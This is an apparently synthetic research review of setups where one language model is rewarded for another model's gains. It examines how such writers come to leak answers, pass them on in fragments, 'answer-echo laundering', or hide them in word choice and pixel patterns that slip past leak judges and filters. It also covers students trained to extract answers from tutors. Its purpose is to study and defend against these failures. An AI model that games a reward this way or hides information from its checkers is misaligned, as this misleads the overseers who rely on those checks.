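# Telling insight from smuggled answers when one model is rewarded for another's gains

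## How a model comes to be rewarded for another model's gains

Researchers sometimes train one language model to write text for a second to read, and reward the first by how well the second then performs. The text may be a hint on a maths problem, a worked explanation or a set of standing instructions. Some groups want to build tutors, some want training data for smaller models, and some want to help a model with problems it never solves alone. Others hope to put what a model has learned into readable words. They all want the score to rise because the text teaches something, but a higher score doesn't establish this, since a text that gives away the answer raises it too.

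In this report, the writer is the model that is rewarded, and the solver is the model whose gains determine the reward. The prefix is the text the solver reads before it answers. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the solver's output. The gain is the solver's score with the prefix minus its score without it.

Suppose a weak solver has to find the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and succeeds in two attempts out of ten. With the prefix "try factoring the left-hand side", it succeeds in six, a gain of 0.4. With the factorisation (x − 2)(x − 3) written out, it succeeds in nine, a gain of 0.7. With "the answer is 3", it succeeds every time, a gain of 0.8. A teacher would probably rank these hints in the opposite order. The numbers are invented, but the first two hints come from Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026). *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* points out that the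 first suggests a strategy the solver could have found on its own, while the second performs the critical step for it.

### Rewards, log probabilities and divergences

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same input, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the better-scoring outputs more probable. This requires no examples of good outputs, but it reinforces high-scoring outputs regardless of why they scored well.

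Several of the systems below use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It judges each output only against the others in its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every output in a group fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Xia and colleagues wanted a hint writer for this reason, because a hint that turns eight failures into five failures and three successes gives the solver something to learn from.

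Later measures rely on log probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is usually tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. A log probability is zero for a certainty and grows more negative as the text becomes less likely. If a prefix lifts the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the log probability rises from −1.61 to −0.22. The difference, 1.39, is the natural logarithm of four, because the answer has become four times as probable. Used as a reward, log probability shows progress even when the solver still fails every time.

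The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q. Draw outputs from P, take the difference of the two log probabilities for each, and average:

KL(P‖Q) = average over a drawn from P of [log P(a) − log Q(a)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. For a fair coin P and a coin Q that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. The log ratio on a single draw can serve as a rough estimate, and *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) uses the log ratio on each sampled token this way. Trainers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep a model close to the version it started from.

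### What the writer sees, and how many questions it writes for

A writer can only give away an answer that it has, so it makes a difference what the designers put in front of it.

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give the writer the question and the full solution, and ask for an explanation that connects the two. The main part of the reward is the log probability that a small student model assigns to the solution after reading the question and the explanation. The three argue that a good teacher can explain known theorems without having to discover them. Providing the solution means the writer doesn't have to search for it, the step at which reinforcement learning fails on hard problems. Xia and colleagues also show their writer one of the solver's failed attempts, along with the question and a reference solution, so that the hint can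 address the actual mistake.

Other designers withhold the reference answer. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a tutor that sees a maths problem and talks a weak student model through it over several turns. Their reward is the gain as defined above: the student's accuracy after tutoring minus its accuracy without tutoring, each estimated from repeated tests. The student solves 36% of the problems unaided, 48.6% after sessions with the untrained tutor and 69.0% after sessions with the trained one. Even without the reference answer, the tutor will usually have the right answer, because it first drafts its own solution and keeps it in view, and the researchers dropped problems beyond its abilities. They therefore added a checker that blocks any message revealing the final answer.

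Subtracting the unaided score from this reward leaves the incentive to leak answers unchanged. The student's weights never change, so its unaided accuracy is a constant, and as Xu and colleagues note, maximising the improvement is then equivalent to maximising the final result. The subtraction does make the number easier to interpret.

A writer may also see neither the question at hand nor its answer. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, use a single system prompt, a block of standing instructions, for every question in a task. They search for a better prompt without changing any weights. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a post on an earlier version of the paper, describes the search loop. The solver answers many training questions under the current prompt, and a reward function scores the answers. Another model then reads the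 questions, answers and scores and proposes a better prompt, and the search keeps the prompts that do best. The model proposing prompts therefore sees training questions, but the prompt is fixed before the solver gets a new one.

Set-ups also differ in whether the writer produces a new text for each question or one text for all of them. The writer can easily smuggle the answer into a text for a single question, but a prompt shared across thousands of questions has much less room for each answer.

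Some designs fit neither description neatly. In *RoDeL* (2026), the writer reads a document and produces a set of answers about it, and a training step stores them in a small add-on to the student's weights. The reward is how well the student then answers questions on the document, less a penalty for invalid responses. The student never has the writer's text in its context while it answers.

### Why stating the answer pays best

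Write x for the question, y for the right answer and e for the prefix. P(y|x) is the probability that the solver gives to y from the question alone, and P(y|x,e) the probability after it has also read e. Bayes' rule relates them:

P(y|x,e) = P(e|x,y) · P(y|x) / P(e|x)

Take logarithms and move one term across:

log P(y|x,e) − log P(y|x) = log P(e|x,y) − log P(e|x)

The left side is the gain, measured in log probability. The right side compares how likely the text would be if y were the answer with how likely it is on average over all the answers the solver considers possible. *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, an essay on interpretability, starts from the same identity and concludes that a good explanation must discriminate. If a text is equally likely whatever the answer is, the two terms on the right cancel and the text contributes nothing. The gain is negative,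 and the right answer becomes less probable, when the text is less likely given that answer than it is on average.

A solver gives each of the four options in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.25. It then reads a text that is three times as likely to appear when C is correct as when any other option is. This raises its probability for C to 0.5, a gain of 0.69 in log probability. A text that would appear only if C were correct would raise it to 1, for the maximum gain of 1.39. "The answer is C" is such a text if the solver treats the writer as reliable, so even a sound and completely convincing argument for C can do no better.

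A reward for gain alone therefore favours whatever text most strongly signals the answer to the solver, and the simplest such text states the answer. It is short, requires no understanding of the problem, and can be worded the same way for every question. A writer with the answer in its input only has to copy it. *REV* (2022), a study of how to evaluate written explanations, uses the term "vacuous rationale" for a sentence that merely combines the question with the answer and still leads a reader to the right prediction.

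The identity involves only the current question, so the reward doesn't measure whether the text would help with the next problem. Cetin and colleagues saw that in their own set-up, an explanation that just repeated the solution would make the solution very probable but teach nothing general. They added a second term to the reward, a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the writer's distribution over the words of the explanation, given the question and solution, and the student's, given only the question. This penalty is an average of log P(e|x,y) − log P(e|x), where the first probability comes from the writer and the second from the student. It therefore penalizes nearly the same quantity that produces the gain, so the effect of the reward must depend a good deal on how the two terms are weighted.

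The problem also arises on questions without right answers. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts a reader's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Its explanation is that the reward favours any strategy associated with larger shifts, whether or not it is honest.

The algebra holds exactly only when all the probabilities come from a single consistent set. The probability that a real language model assigns to a text given an answer may not be consistent with the probability it assigns to the answer given the text. For actual solvers, the identity is therefore only an approximate guide to what the reward favours.

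### "I will output X"

In early 2026, an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, reached the same problem from a different question. It concerned the post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, which asked whether models can describe what they have learned. In one task, the model saw a table that turned Greek letters into numbers, another that turned numbers into colours, and a pair of letters. The correct colour was the one matched to the difference between the two letters' numbers, a rule the instructions never mentioned. The researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on this and three other tasks together, having them answer without writing out any reasoning. The models got better at the tasks but, when asked to explain themselves, mostly made up incorrect reasons. They could sometimes state the rule for sorting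 a list in increasing order, but the researchers suspected that they were guessing the obvious rule.

A commenter, StanislavKrym, proposed a way to train the missing ability. Trainers would first teach a model to answer two kinds of task. They would then use reinforcement learning to reward it when the reasoning it writes for the first kind leads an untrained copy of the model to the same answer. Finally, they would test whether its reasoning on the second kind also leads the untrained copy to the right answers. This avoids needing a judge to decide what a good explanation sounds like. The untrained copy lacks the subtraction rule, so reasoning that leads it to the right colour ought to contain the rule.

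Caleb Biddulph, of the prompt optimization work, replied that a model which sees the task "could just say 'I will output X'", where X is the correct answer. The untrained copy would then also respond with X. To prevent this, Biddulph suggested using the same prompt for all tasks. Emil Ryd, an author of the original post, agreed with the objection and wrote, "I'm not really sure how to fix this." Ryd thought a shared set of rules might work, but that training could be hard to start if the model could not initially put its rules into words.

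The proposal's final step, a test on new tasks, would not catch the shortcut either. The model has learned to answer both kinds of task, so a habit of announcing its answer works just as well on the second kind. The test shows that some habit carries over, but that habit could be announcing answers.

Ryd also questioned Biddulph about the prompt optimization work itself. Searching for a helpful prompt does not get the model to describe its own processing, so it does not test whether the model can. An explanation can be right about the task and useful to any reader, yet describe a different method from the one the writer used. Biddulph had already suggested an experiment that comes closer to testing this ability, in which researchers teach a model various tasks, then teach it to write prompts that get an untrained version of itself to do them.

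### Imitative generalisation

The wish for text of this kind predates these experiments and comes from a worry about oversight that Barnes (2021) describes in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. People can train a model only on questions they can answer or check. On other questions, the model may still answer as a person would, even when it has better information. Overseers who lack that information could then approve plans that look good but have serious bad consequences. If training could put the model's knowledge into a form people can use, they could judge its proposals for themselves. Biddulph and Carroll have a related, more immediate reason. Reinforcement learning leaves its strategies in the weights, where they are hard to read, whereas a person can read a prompt and delete the parts that exploit the reward.

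Barnes was explaining a mechanism that Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, had proposed half a year earlier. Suppose there is a large set D of past questions with known answers, too large for anyone to study, and a new set of questions without answers. The method searches for a text Z, say a few pages of background material, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + the sum over all (x, y) in D of log P(y|x,Z)

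Here P(y|x,Z) is the probability that a person gives to the known answer y when taking Z as true, and Prior(Z) is how probable the person finds Z when considering it alone. People don't have time to make so many judgments, so models learn to imitate both kinds. Once the search has selected a Z, people use it to answer a sample of the new questions, and a final model learns to imitate those answers. The model never has to extrapolate from the old questions to the new ones, because people do that using Z.

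Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled pictures stands on snow, but some in the new pictures stand on grass. Two descriptions fit the labelled pictures equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in the lower half". A neural network won't necessarily favour the first. A person finds the second absurd, so it scores low on the prior term.

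The prior also distinguishes this scheme from a plain reward for gain. Suppose Z contains the line "the answer to question 17 is yes", and a person reading the rest of Z would have given that a probability of one half. The line raises the second term by at most log 2, but it also makes Z as a whole half as probable, which lowers the first term by log 2. If the line has no bearing on other questions, the total does not rise. A general rule also lowers the first term only once, but it can raise the second term on every question to which it applies. If the probabilities are consistent, listing answers can therefore never increase the total. This protection depends on the quality of the prior, and people are not good at judging how probable a long text of interlocking claims is. Barnes suggests asking them only to compare two texts, which is easier but does not remove the difficulty.

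Barnes and Christiano both acknowledged obstacles. Searching over long texts is hard, and Barnes doubts that text can efficiently convey some kinds of knowledge, such as protein folding. Christiano grew more doubtful in later comments under the post, writing that to match what a network has learned, Z might have to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that Z could carry information in patterns that no human would understand. Christiano answered that Z's only purpose is to help a human make predictions. This is somewhat reassuring, since a code that people cannot read does not help them predict, but it is much less so when the solver is a language model instead of a person.

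Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* saw "big similarities" between it and prompt optimisation, and knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation. Both methods do search for one readable text that improves predictions across a whole dataset. But the basic prompt search has no term for how plausible the text is, and its solver is a model rather than a human.

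### What a gain can come from

When a prefix raises a solver's score, at least seven explanations are open, and several may hold for the same text.

- Insight: the text contains something whose benefit carries over to new problems, other solvers and other wordings. In the task with the two tables, "subtract the smaller number from the larger, then look up the colour" would qualify.
- Steering: the text makes the solver use an ability or a format that it already had. "Work step by step and put the final answer in a box" can raise a score without adding any knowledge.
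- Leak: the text states the answer in readable form, or a step that amounts to it, as the written-out factorisation does for the quadratic.
- Encoding: the text carries the answer in something other than its plain meaning, such as word choice or order. An explanation might open with a particular word whenever the answer is C.
- Solver quirk: the text suits a peculiarity of one model. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes optimized prompts full of odd, non-English tokens that drive a model's output much as ordinary prompts do. These also work on a variety of other models, so a text can be unreadable without being tied to a single solver.
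- Grader exploit: the solver's output scores better without being better. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks the solver builds a chain of words and then criticises its own work, and the model that grades the chain reads the criticism. Instructions to sound certain can therefore raise the score.
- Contamination: the test questions or their answers were already in the solver's training data, and the text triggers recall. A hint that names the competition a problem came from might be enough.

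## Answers stated in the text, and the filters that look for them

Stating the answer earns the writer the most reward, so most designers tell it not to and then check the text with a second model or a mechanical test. These filters catch the most obvious leaks. Whether they catch subtler ones depends on what their designers count as a leak, and those definitions vary considerably.

### Training a model to write abstractions

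*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) aims to get models to try several approaches to a maths problem instead of working longer on one. One model, the writer, reads a problem and proposes an "abstraction", a short passage about a technique, a useful fact or a common mistake. A second model, the solver, then receives both the problem and the abstraction and writes an answer.

One competition problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. In the abstraction, the writer suggests describing each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors. Whether the set meets the condition then depends only on the largest exponent of each prime. A short example applies this idea to a number whose prime factors are 2 and 5, and the solver applies it to 2025, whose prime factors are 3 and 5.

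Small models don't write useful abstractions without preparation, so training starts from examples. Qwen3 models attempted the training problems, and o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, summarised what was useful in the attempts. The researchers kept only abstractions that raised a solver's success rate without leaking the answer. To check for leaks, they gave a model each abstraction without its problem. For the abstractions they kept, the model produced no correct answer in 16 samples. The writer then learned to imitate the remaining abstractions.

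In the reinforcement learning stage, the writer sees the problem but not the answer. For an abstraction z on a problem x, it receives

r(x, z) = the solver's average accuracy on x after reading z

The prompt for the model that writes the abstraction says not to reveal the solution, and a model judge checks that the abstraction does not contain the answer. The solver, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trains alongside the abstraction writer and gets its own reward for correct answers.

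Qu and colleagues saw three weaknesses in this design. A writer that learns to solve the problem still gets a high reward, even though its text is not the kind of abstraction they want. The writer cannot learn from a solver that always fails or always succeeds. And the solver may learn to ignore the abstractions. To counter this, they mixed in problems without an abstraction, on which the solver gets no reward even when it is right. A KL penalty keeps the solver close to its original behaviour on those problems, so it can raise its reward only by using abstractions.

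This remedy targets the solver that ignores what it reads. It doesn't change the formula for the writer's reward, so a writer that solves the problem and passes on the result still gets full marks. Only the instruction and the judge guard against this. The remedy's measured effect was also small. On AIME 2025, a difficult American school math competition, it raised accuracy with abstractions from 37.1% to 37.5%, while starting the training on easy problems added another five points.

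After the full training, the solver got 38.0% on AIME 2025 without abstractions and 42.5% with them, averaged over four abstractions per problem, a gain of 4.4 points. On two other maths benchmarks it gained 1.3 and 1.1 points. Qu and colleagues also report 48.3% on AIME for the best of the four abstractions, but finding the best one requires grading the answers first. These modest gains don't rule out leaking. A writer that never sees the answers can leak only those it can work out, and it probably can't work out most AIME answers, so leaking might also have produced modest gains.

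The trained writer's abstractions also helped o4-mini, raising its accuracy from 80.38% to 85.83%. The share of questions it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 84.77% to 90.00%. The abstractions are therefore unlikely to help only because they suit a quirk of the small solver. The gains are weaker evidence against leaked answers, because a correct answer would help any solver. However, the writer is a weaker model than o4-mini and could help it by leaking only if it found answers that o4-mini misses, which counts against leaks.

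Qu and colleagues also had a model sort the abstractions into categories, and found notably more "blind-follow" abstractions after training. These give a procedure that the reader can carry out without further insight, such as a formula for the number of digits in a large number. That formula works on many problems, so it is not a leak. But one would expect this shift from a reward for the solver's accuracy, which favours text that leaves the solver less to do.

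Outside maths, the researchers tested abstractions that o4-mini wrote for whole tasks, such as classifying mushrooms or legal questions. Over 37 tasks, these raised a smaller model's average accuracy on unseen examples from 50% to 68%. A leak is a poor explanation, since one short text can't hold the answers to many examples its writer hasn't seen. Some of the gain may be steering. For example, when identifying types of dry bean, the smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, got nothing right without an abstraction, which is worse than guessing and suggests trouble with the format or the labels.

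### What the abstraction-only check misses

One test gives a solver the abstraction without the problem. If the solver can still produce the right answer, the abstraction must contain it. An abstraction such as "The answer is 237" correctly fails this test.

The reverse doesn't hold. Take a question that lists four cities, with a grader that expects the name of the right one. "Choose the second option" tells a solver nothing if it can't see the list, and everything if it can. The text passes the check and gives the answer away completely. (If the grader accepts a letter, the solver can reply "B" without seeing the question, and the check works.)

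This also happens outside multiple choice. The answer to the problem about the divisors of 2025 is 237. An invented hint might read "subtract 1,788 from the number whose divisors the question is about". A solver can't get the answer from the hint alone, but one who also has the question can get it by subtraction, without any number theory.

The check estimates P(y|e), the probability of the right answer given only the text. A leak depends on P(y|x,e), the probability when the solver also has the question. The question and the text can together determine the answer even when neither gives any information about it alone. The check therefore rules out only text that gives the answer by itself.

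Sixteen samples are also few for judging a single abstraction. A text that yields the right answer 5% of the time has a 44% chance of producing no correct answers in 16 tries, and one that yields it 17% of the time would still pass about once in twenty times. But if a question has four options and the grader accepts letters, about 99% of harmless texts would fail, because blind guessing is right a quarter of the time.

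A judge that reads the problem, the answer and the text together could catch both hints. RLAD's model judge may therefore be the more useful safeguard, if its instructions cover more than literal statements of the answer.

### Putting a price on telling

Work on tutoring shows what happens when such a judge becomes part of the reward. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters, the writer in this case, on conversations with a simulated student, the solver. The tutor sees the problem but no reference solution. After the conversation, the student writes eight solutions with the whole dialogue still in view. Writing s for the share that are correct, the reward is

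r = s if every judge accepts the conversation, and s − λ if any judge rejects it

λ sets the size of the penalty for a rejection. There are two judge prompts, one for style and one for leakage. The leakage prompt contains instructions to reject a tutor that gives the full answer upfront, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the whole solution without involving the student. The tutor may still confirm correct reasoning and explain more when the student is stuck.

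The table gives the student's gain and the share of conversations with a leak on 500 held-out problems.

| Tutor | Student's gain (percentage points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The row for λ = 0 is the clearest evidence in these studies that rewarding gain teaches a tutor to leak answers. The tutor's prompt forbade revealing the answer at any point, yet training tripled the leak rate. With a penalty, leaks became much rarer and the student gained less. The figures don't rise or fall steadily from row to row, so small differences between neighbouring settings probably mean little.

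Suppose honest teaching brings the student to 40% and telling it the answer brings it to 90%. Telling then earns an extra 0.5, minus an expected penalty of λ multiplied by the chance that the judge notices. At λ = 0.75, the judge has to notice more than two leaks in three for honest teaching to earn the higher reward. A leak that the judge never recognises is not penalised at any λ, so training favours those leaks.

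Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues guarded against this by measuring leaks with a different model from the one that judged during training. Both judges used the same leakage prompt, though. Changing the model helps when the tutor has learned to fool one particular judge, but it can't reveal a kind of leak that the prompt permits.

A conversation that they present as a good example shows the difficulty. In the problem, a pupil presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9, and the question is what the result should have been. The number entered was 81, so the right answer is 6,561. The tutor, trained at λ = 0.75, has the student work out 9² and then says the correct answer would have been 81. It adds that "we're not giving the answer away", and the student repeats 81. The tutor stated its answer, which was wrong, but the caption describes a teacher who guides the student without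 directly giving the answer.

Instructions not to leak answers seem to work much better when no reward encourages the hint writer to leak them. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Fix, Reason*, used a large model to help a smaller one answer questions about videos. The large model sees the right answer, but its weights never change. With no restrictions, it leaked in 39.5% of cases, and partial leaks outnumbered direct ones. Requiring a fixed format cut this to 19.5%, and listing forbidden kinds of hint cut it to 5.5%. With both measures, the researchers found no leaks in 200 interactions checked by hand. One forbidden hint was "There are exactly 3 people in frame 15". The model should instead suggest recounting the people in frames 13 to 17. These rates are weak evidence of how well the same instructions would work if the hint writer were being trained on the smaller model's success.

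### The no-handover gate

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) replaces the 2025 team's adjustable penalty with gates. If the tutor hands over the solution or says something false, it receives −0.2, however well the student does. Otherwise, its reward is based on the student's gain.

Their definition of handover is much broader than a stated answer. The judge rejects a conversation if the tutor does any of the following:

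- states the final answer, in any form, before the student has written it
- names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything
- lays out the whole path, so that only arithmetic or repetition is left

Naming the step in a question still counts as naming it, as in "What do you get when you factor out x?" The tutor may name a method after the student has tried something, or demonstrate it on a different example. The judge must quote the offending message to reject a conversation.

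In this study, the student is tested on a new problem and can't see the tutor's messages during the test, so giving away the answer should no longer increase the tutor's reward. Even so, a tutor with 4 billion parameters gave away the solution in 61% of conversations when trained without the gates, compared with 31% when trained with them. The student's gain, as a share of the possible improvement, was nearly the same, at 0.23 without the gates and 0.25 with them. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a habit that doesn't reduce the reward. Each version was trained only once, but the difference in how often the tutor gave away the solution is large.

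Even with the gates, the tutor still gave away the answer in nearly a third of conversations. This may be partly because one model judged during training and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the final tutors, and the two may differ on what counts as giving the answer away. A larger tutor, with 27 billion parameters, gave away the answer in only 9% of conversations, but its rate was the same before training.

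During development, the researchers also encountered a trick they call "answer-echo laundering", in which the tutor tells the student the answer and asks the student to repeat it. The student's own words remain visible during the test, so the repeated answer does too. The gate for false statements therefore also rejects tutors that dictate what the student should say.

Leak rates from different studies are hard to compare because a rate means little without the definition and set-up behind it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the untrained model behind the 2025 tutor, leaked in 29% of conversations in the 2025 study and in 93% in the 2026 one. The trained 2025 tutor leaked in 83% by the newer measure. The definition of a leak, the tutor's instructions and the judging model all changed between the studies, so the definition alone may not explain the jump.

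### Students who want the answer

The simulated students in these studies cooperate. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, April 2026) instead tested tutors on students that try to get the answer out of them. The problems were school-level word problems, and the tutors' prompts contained the correct solution with instructions not to reveal it.

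When the researchers only prompted a model to act as such a student, the 2025 tutor leaked in 17% of conversations and its untrained base model in 14%. But the prompted students often dropped the role and solved the problem themselves, which ended the conversation. When the researchers fine-tuned a student to keep asking, the 2025 tutor leaked in 83% of conversations and the base model in 82%. Training the tutor to withhold answers did not make it leak less often, although it lasted longer before leaking, about nine turns on average instead of six.

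A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, went from 4% to 70%. Two defences brought it back to 3% or 4%. In one, the tutor reasons about how to teach before replying, and in the other, a second model checks each reply and a third rewrites it if needed. The same defences left the smaller base model at 38% and 61%.

These tests measure how tutors behave after training, so they don't show what a reward for gain would produce. But they show that a leak rate can be low because the student doesn't press for the answer. A solver that trained for its own score and could talk back to the writer would have the same incentive to extract the answer as the students in these tests.

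Zhao and colleagues count only disclosure of the final answer. Their filter searches each message for the answer's digits, and a judge reads only the messages that contain them. The hint about subtracting 1,788 would not reach the judge, because it doesn't contain "237". They note that GPT-5 withheld answers far more reliably than the other tutors but sometimes gave "overly transparent hints", which this measure counts as successes.

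### Where a key step becomes a leak

The three hints for x² − 5x + 6 = 0 show how much the definitions differ. Every definition treats "the answer is 3" as a leak, but they disagree about the written-out factorisation, (x − 2)(x − 3). A filter for the final answer would probably let it through, since the 3 is part of an expression and not stated as the answer. The 2025 tutoring judge might accept it late in a conversation but reject it in the first message. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether tutors treat all students alike, would exclude it, because its judge checks whether the tutor withholds both the answer and the "key solution steps".

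"Try factoring the left-hand side" passes all or nearly all of these filters, but it fails the no-handover gate if the student hasn't attempted anything yet. The RLAD abstraction about exponents would fail the gate too, because it names the decisive idea at the start. The gate expressly allows the second half of that abstraction, a demonstration on another number.

The gate is strict because Macina and colleagues want the student to choose the method. That is a reasonable aim for a human learner, but it differs from finding text with lasting value. The advice to factor helps with many quadratics, whereas (x − 2)(x − 3) helps only with those that have the same roots. Judged by lasting value, the advice is insight, however early it comes, and a filter that removes it discards what the reward was meant to find.

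A lenient filter, by contrast, can miss solutions given away in pieces. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with little or no penalty sometimes broke the solution into fragments such as "2+3=?", which left the student to do the calculations without making any of the decisions. No single message contains the answer, so a search for its digits may find nothing until the student writes them. The student may still be unable to start the next problem. A judge reading the conversation can only estimate this, but a test on a second problem measures it.

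## Answers encoded in explanations, and measures that correct for them

A leak filter searches for words that give the answer away, but a writer can pass on an answer without any such words. Identifying one of four options takes two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no choices. If a writer opens its explanation with "First" whenever the answer is A, "Note" for B, "Consider" for C and "Recall" for D, the opening word supplies both bits, and the rest of the text can be a sound explanation, a bad one or padding. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each takes about ten bits. A writer can encode one by choosing between two equally good wordings in ten places, and most paragraphs have more than ten such places.

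A judge that reads explanations one at a time will probably miss this, since each opening is unremarkable and the pattern appears only across many questions. The text has plenty of room for a code, but the code also needs a solver that responds to it, which is the harder requirement to meet.

### How two models come to share a code

Training two models together can meet that requirement without anyone intending it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that explain a prediction by pointing to the parts of the input that matter. One model, the selector, sees the whole input and picks a few parts. A second model, the predictor, sees only those parts and guesses the label. Both are trained to make the predictor succeed, with a penalty or limit on the number of parts selected. The selector corresponds to the writer, and the predictor to the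 solver.

One such method, L2X, had to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit correctly from that pixel 96.0% of the time. A pixel's shade can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Each image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one can carry more than nine bits, and identifying a digit takes only 3.3.

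The code probably starts by accident. Early in training, the selector happens to pick some positions slightly more often for some digits. The predictor gains accuracy by learning these associations, and the selector gains by making them more consistent. The penalty on length, meant to keep explanations simple, makes the problem worse. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, and has at least as many parts as there are labels, the best-scoring selector under such a penalty never picks more than one part.

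To expose the code, they built an evaluation called EVAL-X. It trains a separate predictor on images with each pixel shown or hidden by a coin toss. Because the tosses don't depend on the image, the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the digit, and the predictor learns only from the pixels' values. Given L2X's selections, it got 11.4% right, close to chance for ten digits. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its selector against a predictor of this kind, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X. On chest X-rays, where about half the images showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods, almost always placing REAL-X first and usually placing L2X last.

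ROAR, an older evaluation, trains a new predictor on the same kind of masked inputs it will be tested on. Jethani and colleagues point out that such a predictor can learn how the masks encode answers, so those masks score well. A fresh solver fine-tuned on a writer's texts has the same problem, because it can learn the writer's code even though it is a different model. A solver trained on other texts is a better check.

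RLAD also trains its solver alongside the writer, so a private code could have arisen between them, but such a code wouldn't explain why the abstractions helped o4-mini.

### Photographs hidden in maps

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a much richer code in a system of two networks, one that turned aerial photographs into maps and another that turned maps back into photographs. Training favoured maps that looked real and let the second network recover the original photograph. The recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. The first network had stored the missing detail in variations of shade too faint to see.

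The researchers then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, invisible to a person, disrupted the recovered photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it, but smoother changes, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect. The network that recovered the photographs therefore relied mostly on the faint signal and hardly at all on the visible map.

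This experiment also bears on solvers with frozen weights, which can't learn a new code. Chu and colleagues started from an arbitrary map and found alterations, too small to see, that made the recovering network, now fixed, produce a photograph of their choice. The alterations had to be larger when that network had trained for less time, which suggests that it gradually learned to decode hidden information. Freezing the solver thus makes a code harder to establish but doesn't rule one out, because a writer can exploit associations the solver already has. How far this carries over to text is uncertain, since a word can't be changed imperceptibly the way a pixel can.

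Natural-language autoencoders apply a similar reward to text. They describe a model's internal activations in words, and a description counts as faithful if the activation can be regenerated from it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) criticises this measure because it can miss individual false claims.

### What counts as encoding

A measure of encoding needs a definition. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide one for explanations that show part of the input. They imagine a system that has to explain whether a patient has pneumonia or a cold. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows this rule can tell the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

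Such an explanation conveys both the values it shows and the fact that those values were selected. By their definition, an explanation encodes the label if the selection still carries information about the label once the values are known.

They also give a small example. Let a, b and c be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 when c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 when c is 0. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. Someone who learns only that a is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, midway between 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). Someone who also knows how the explanation chooses which flip to show can infer that c is 1 and should say 0.9, and the difference between the two probabilities is the encoding.

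EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log probability of the true label given only the values shown. In this example it works out as follows:

| What the explanation shows | Encodes the label? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | No | −0.33 |
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | −0.44 |
| always a | No | −0.61 |

An explanation that shows every value gets the highest EVAL-X score, and Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation can never reach the best possible score. But if explanations may show only one value, the encoding explanation scores higher than the non-encoding one. This is a serious gap because designers usually want short explanations. Their measure, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a multiple of the information that the choice of which values to show adds. With a large enough multiple, every explanation that encodes ranks below every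 one that doesn't.

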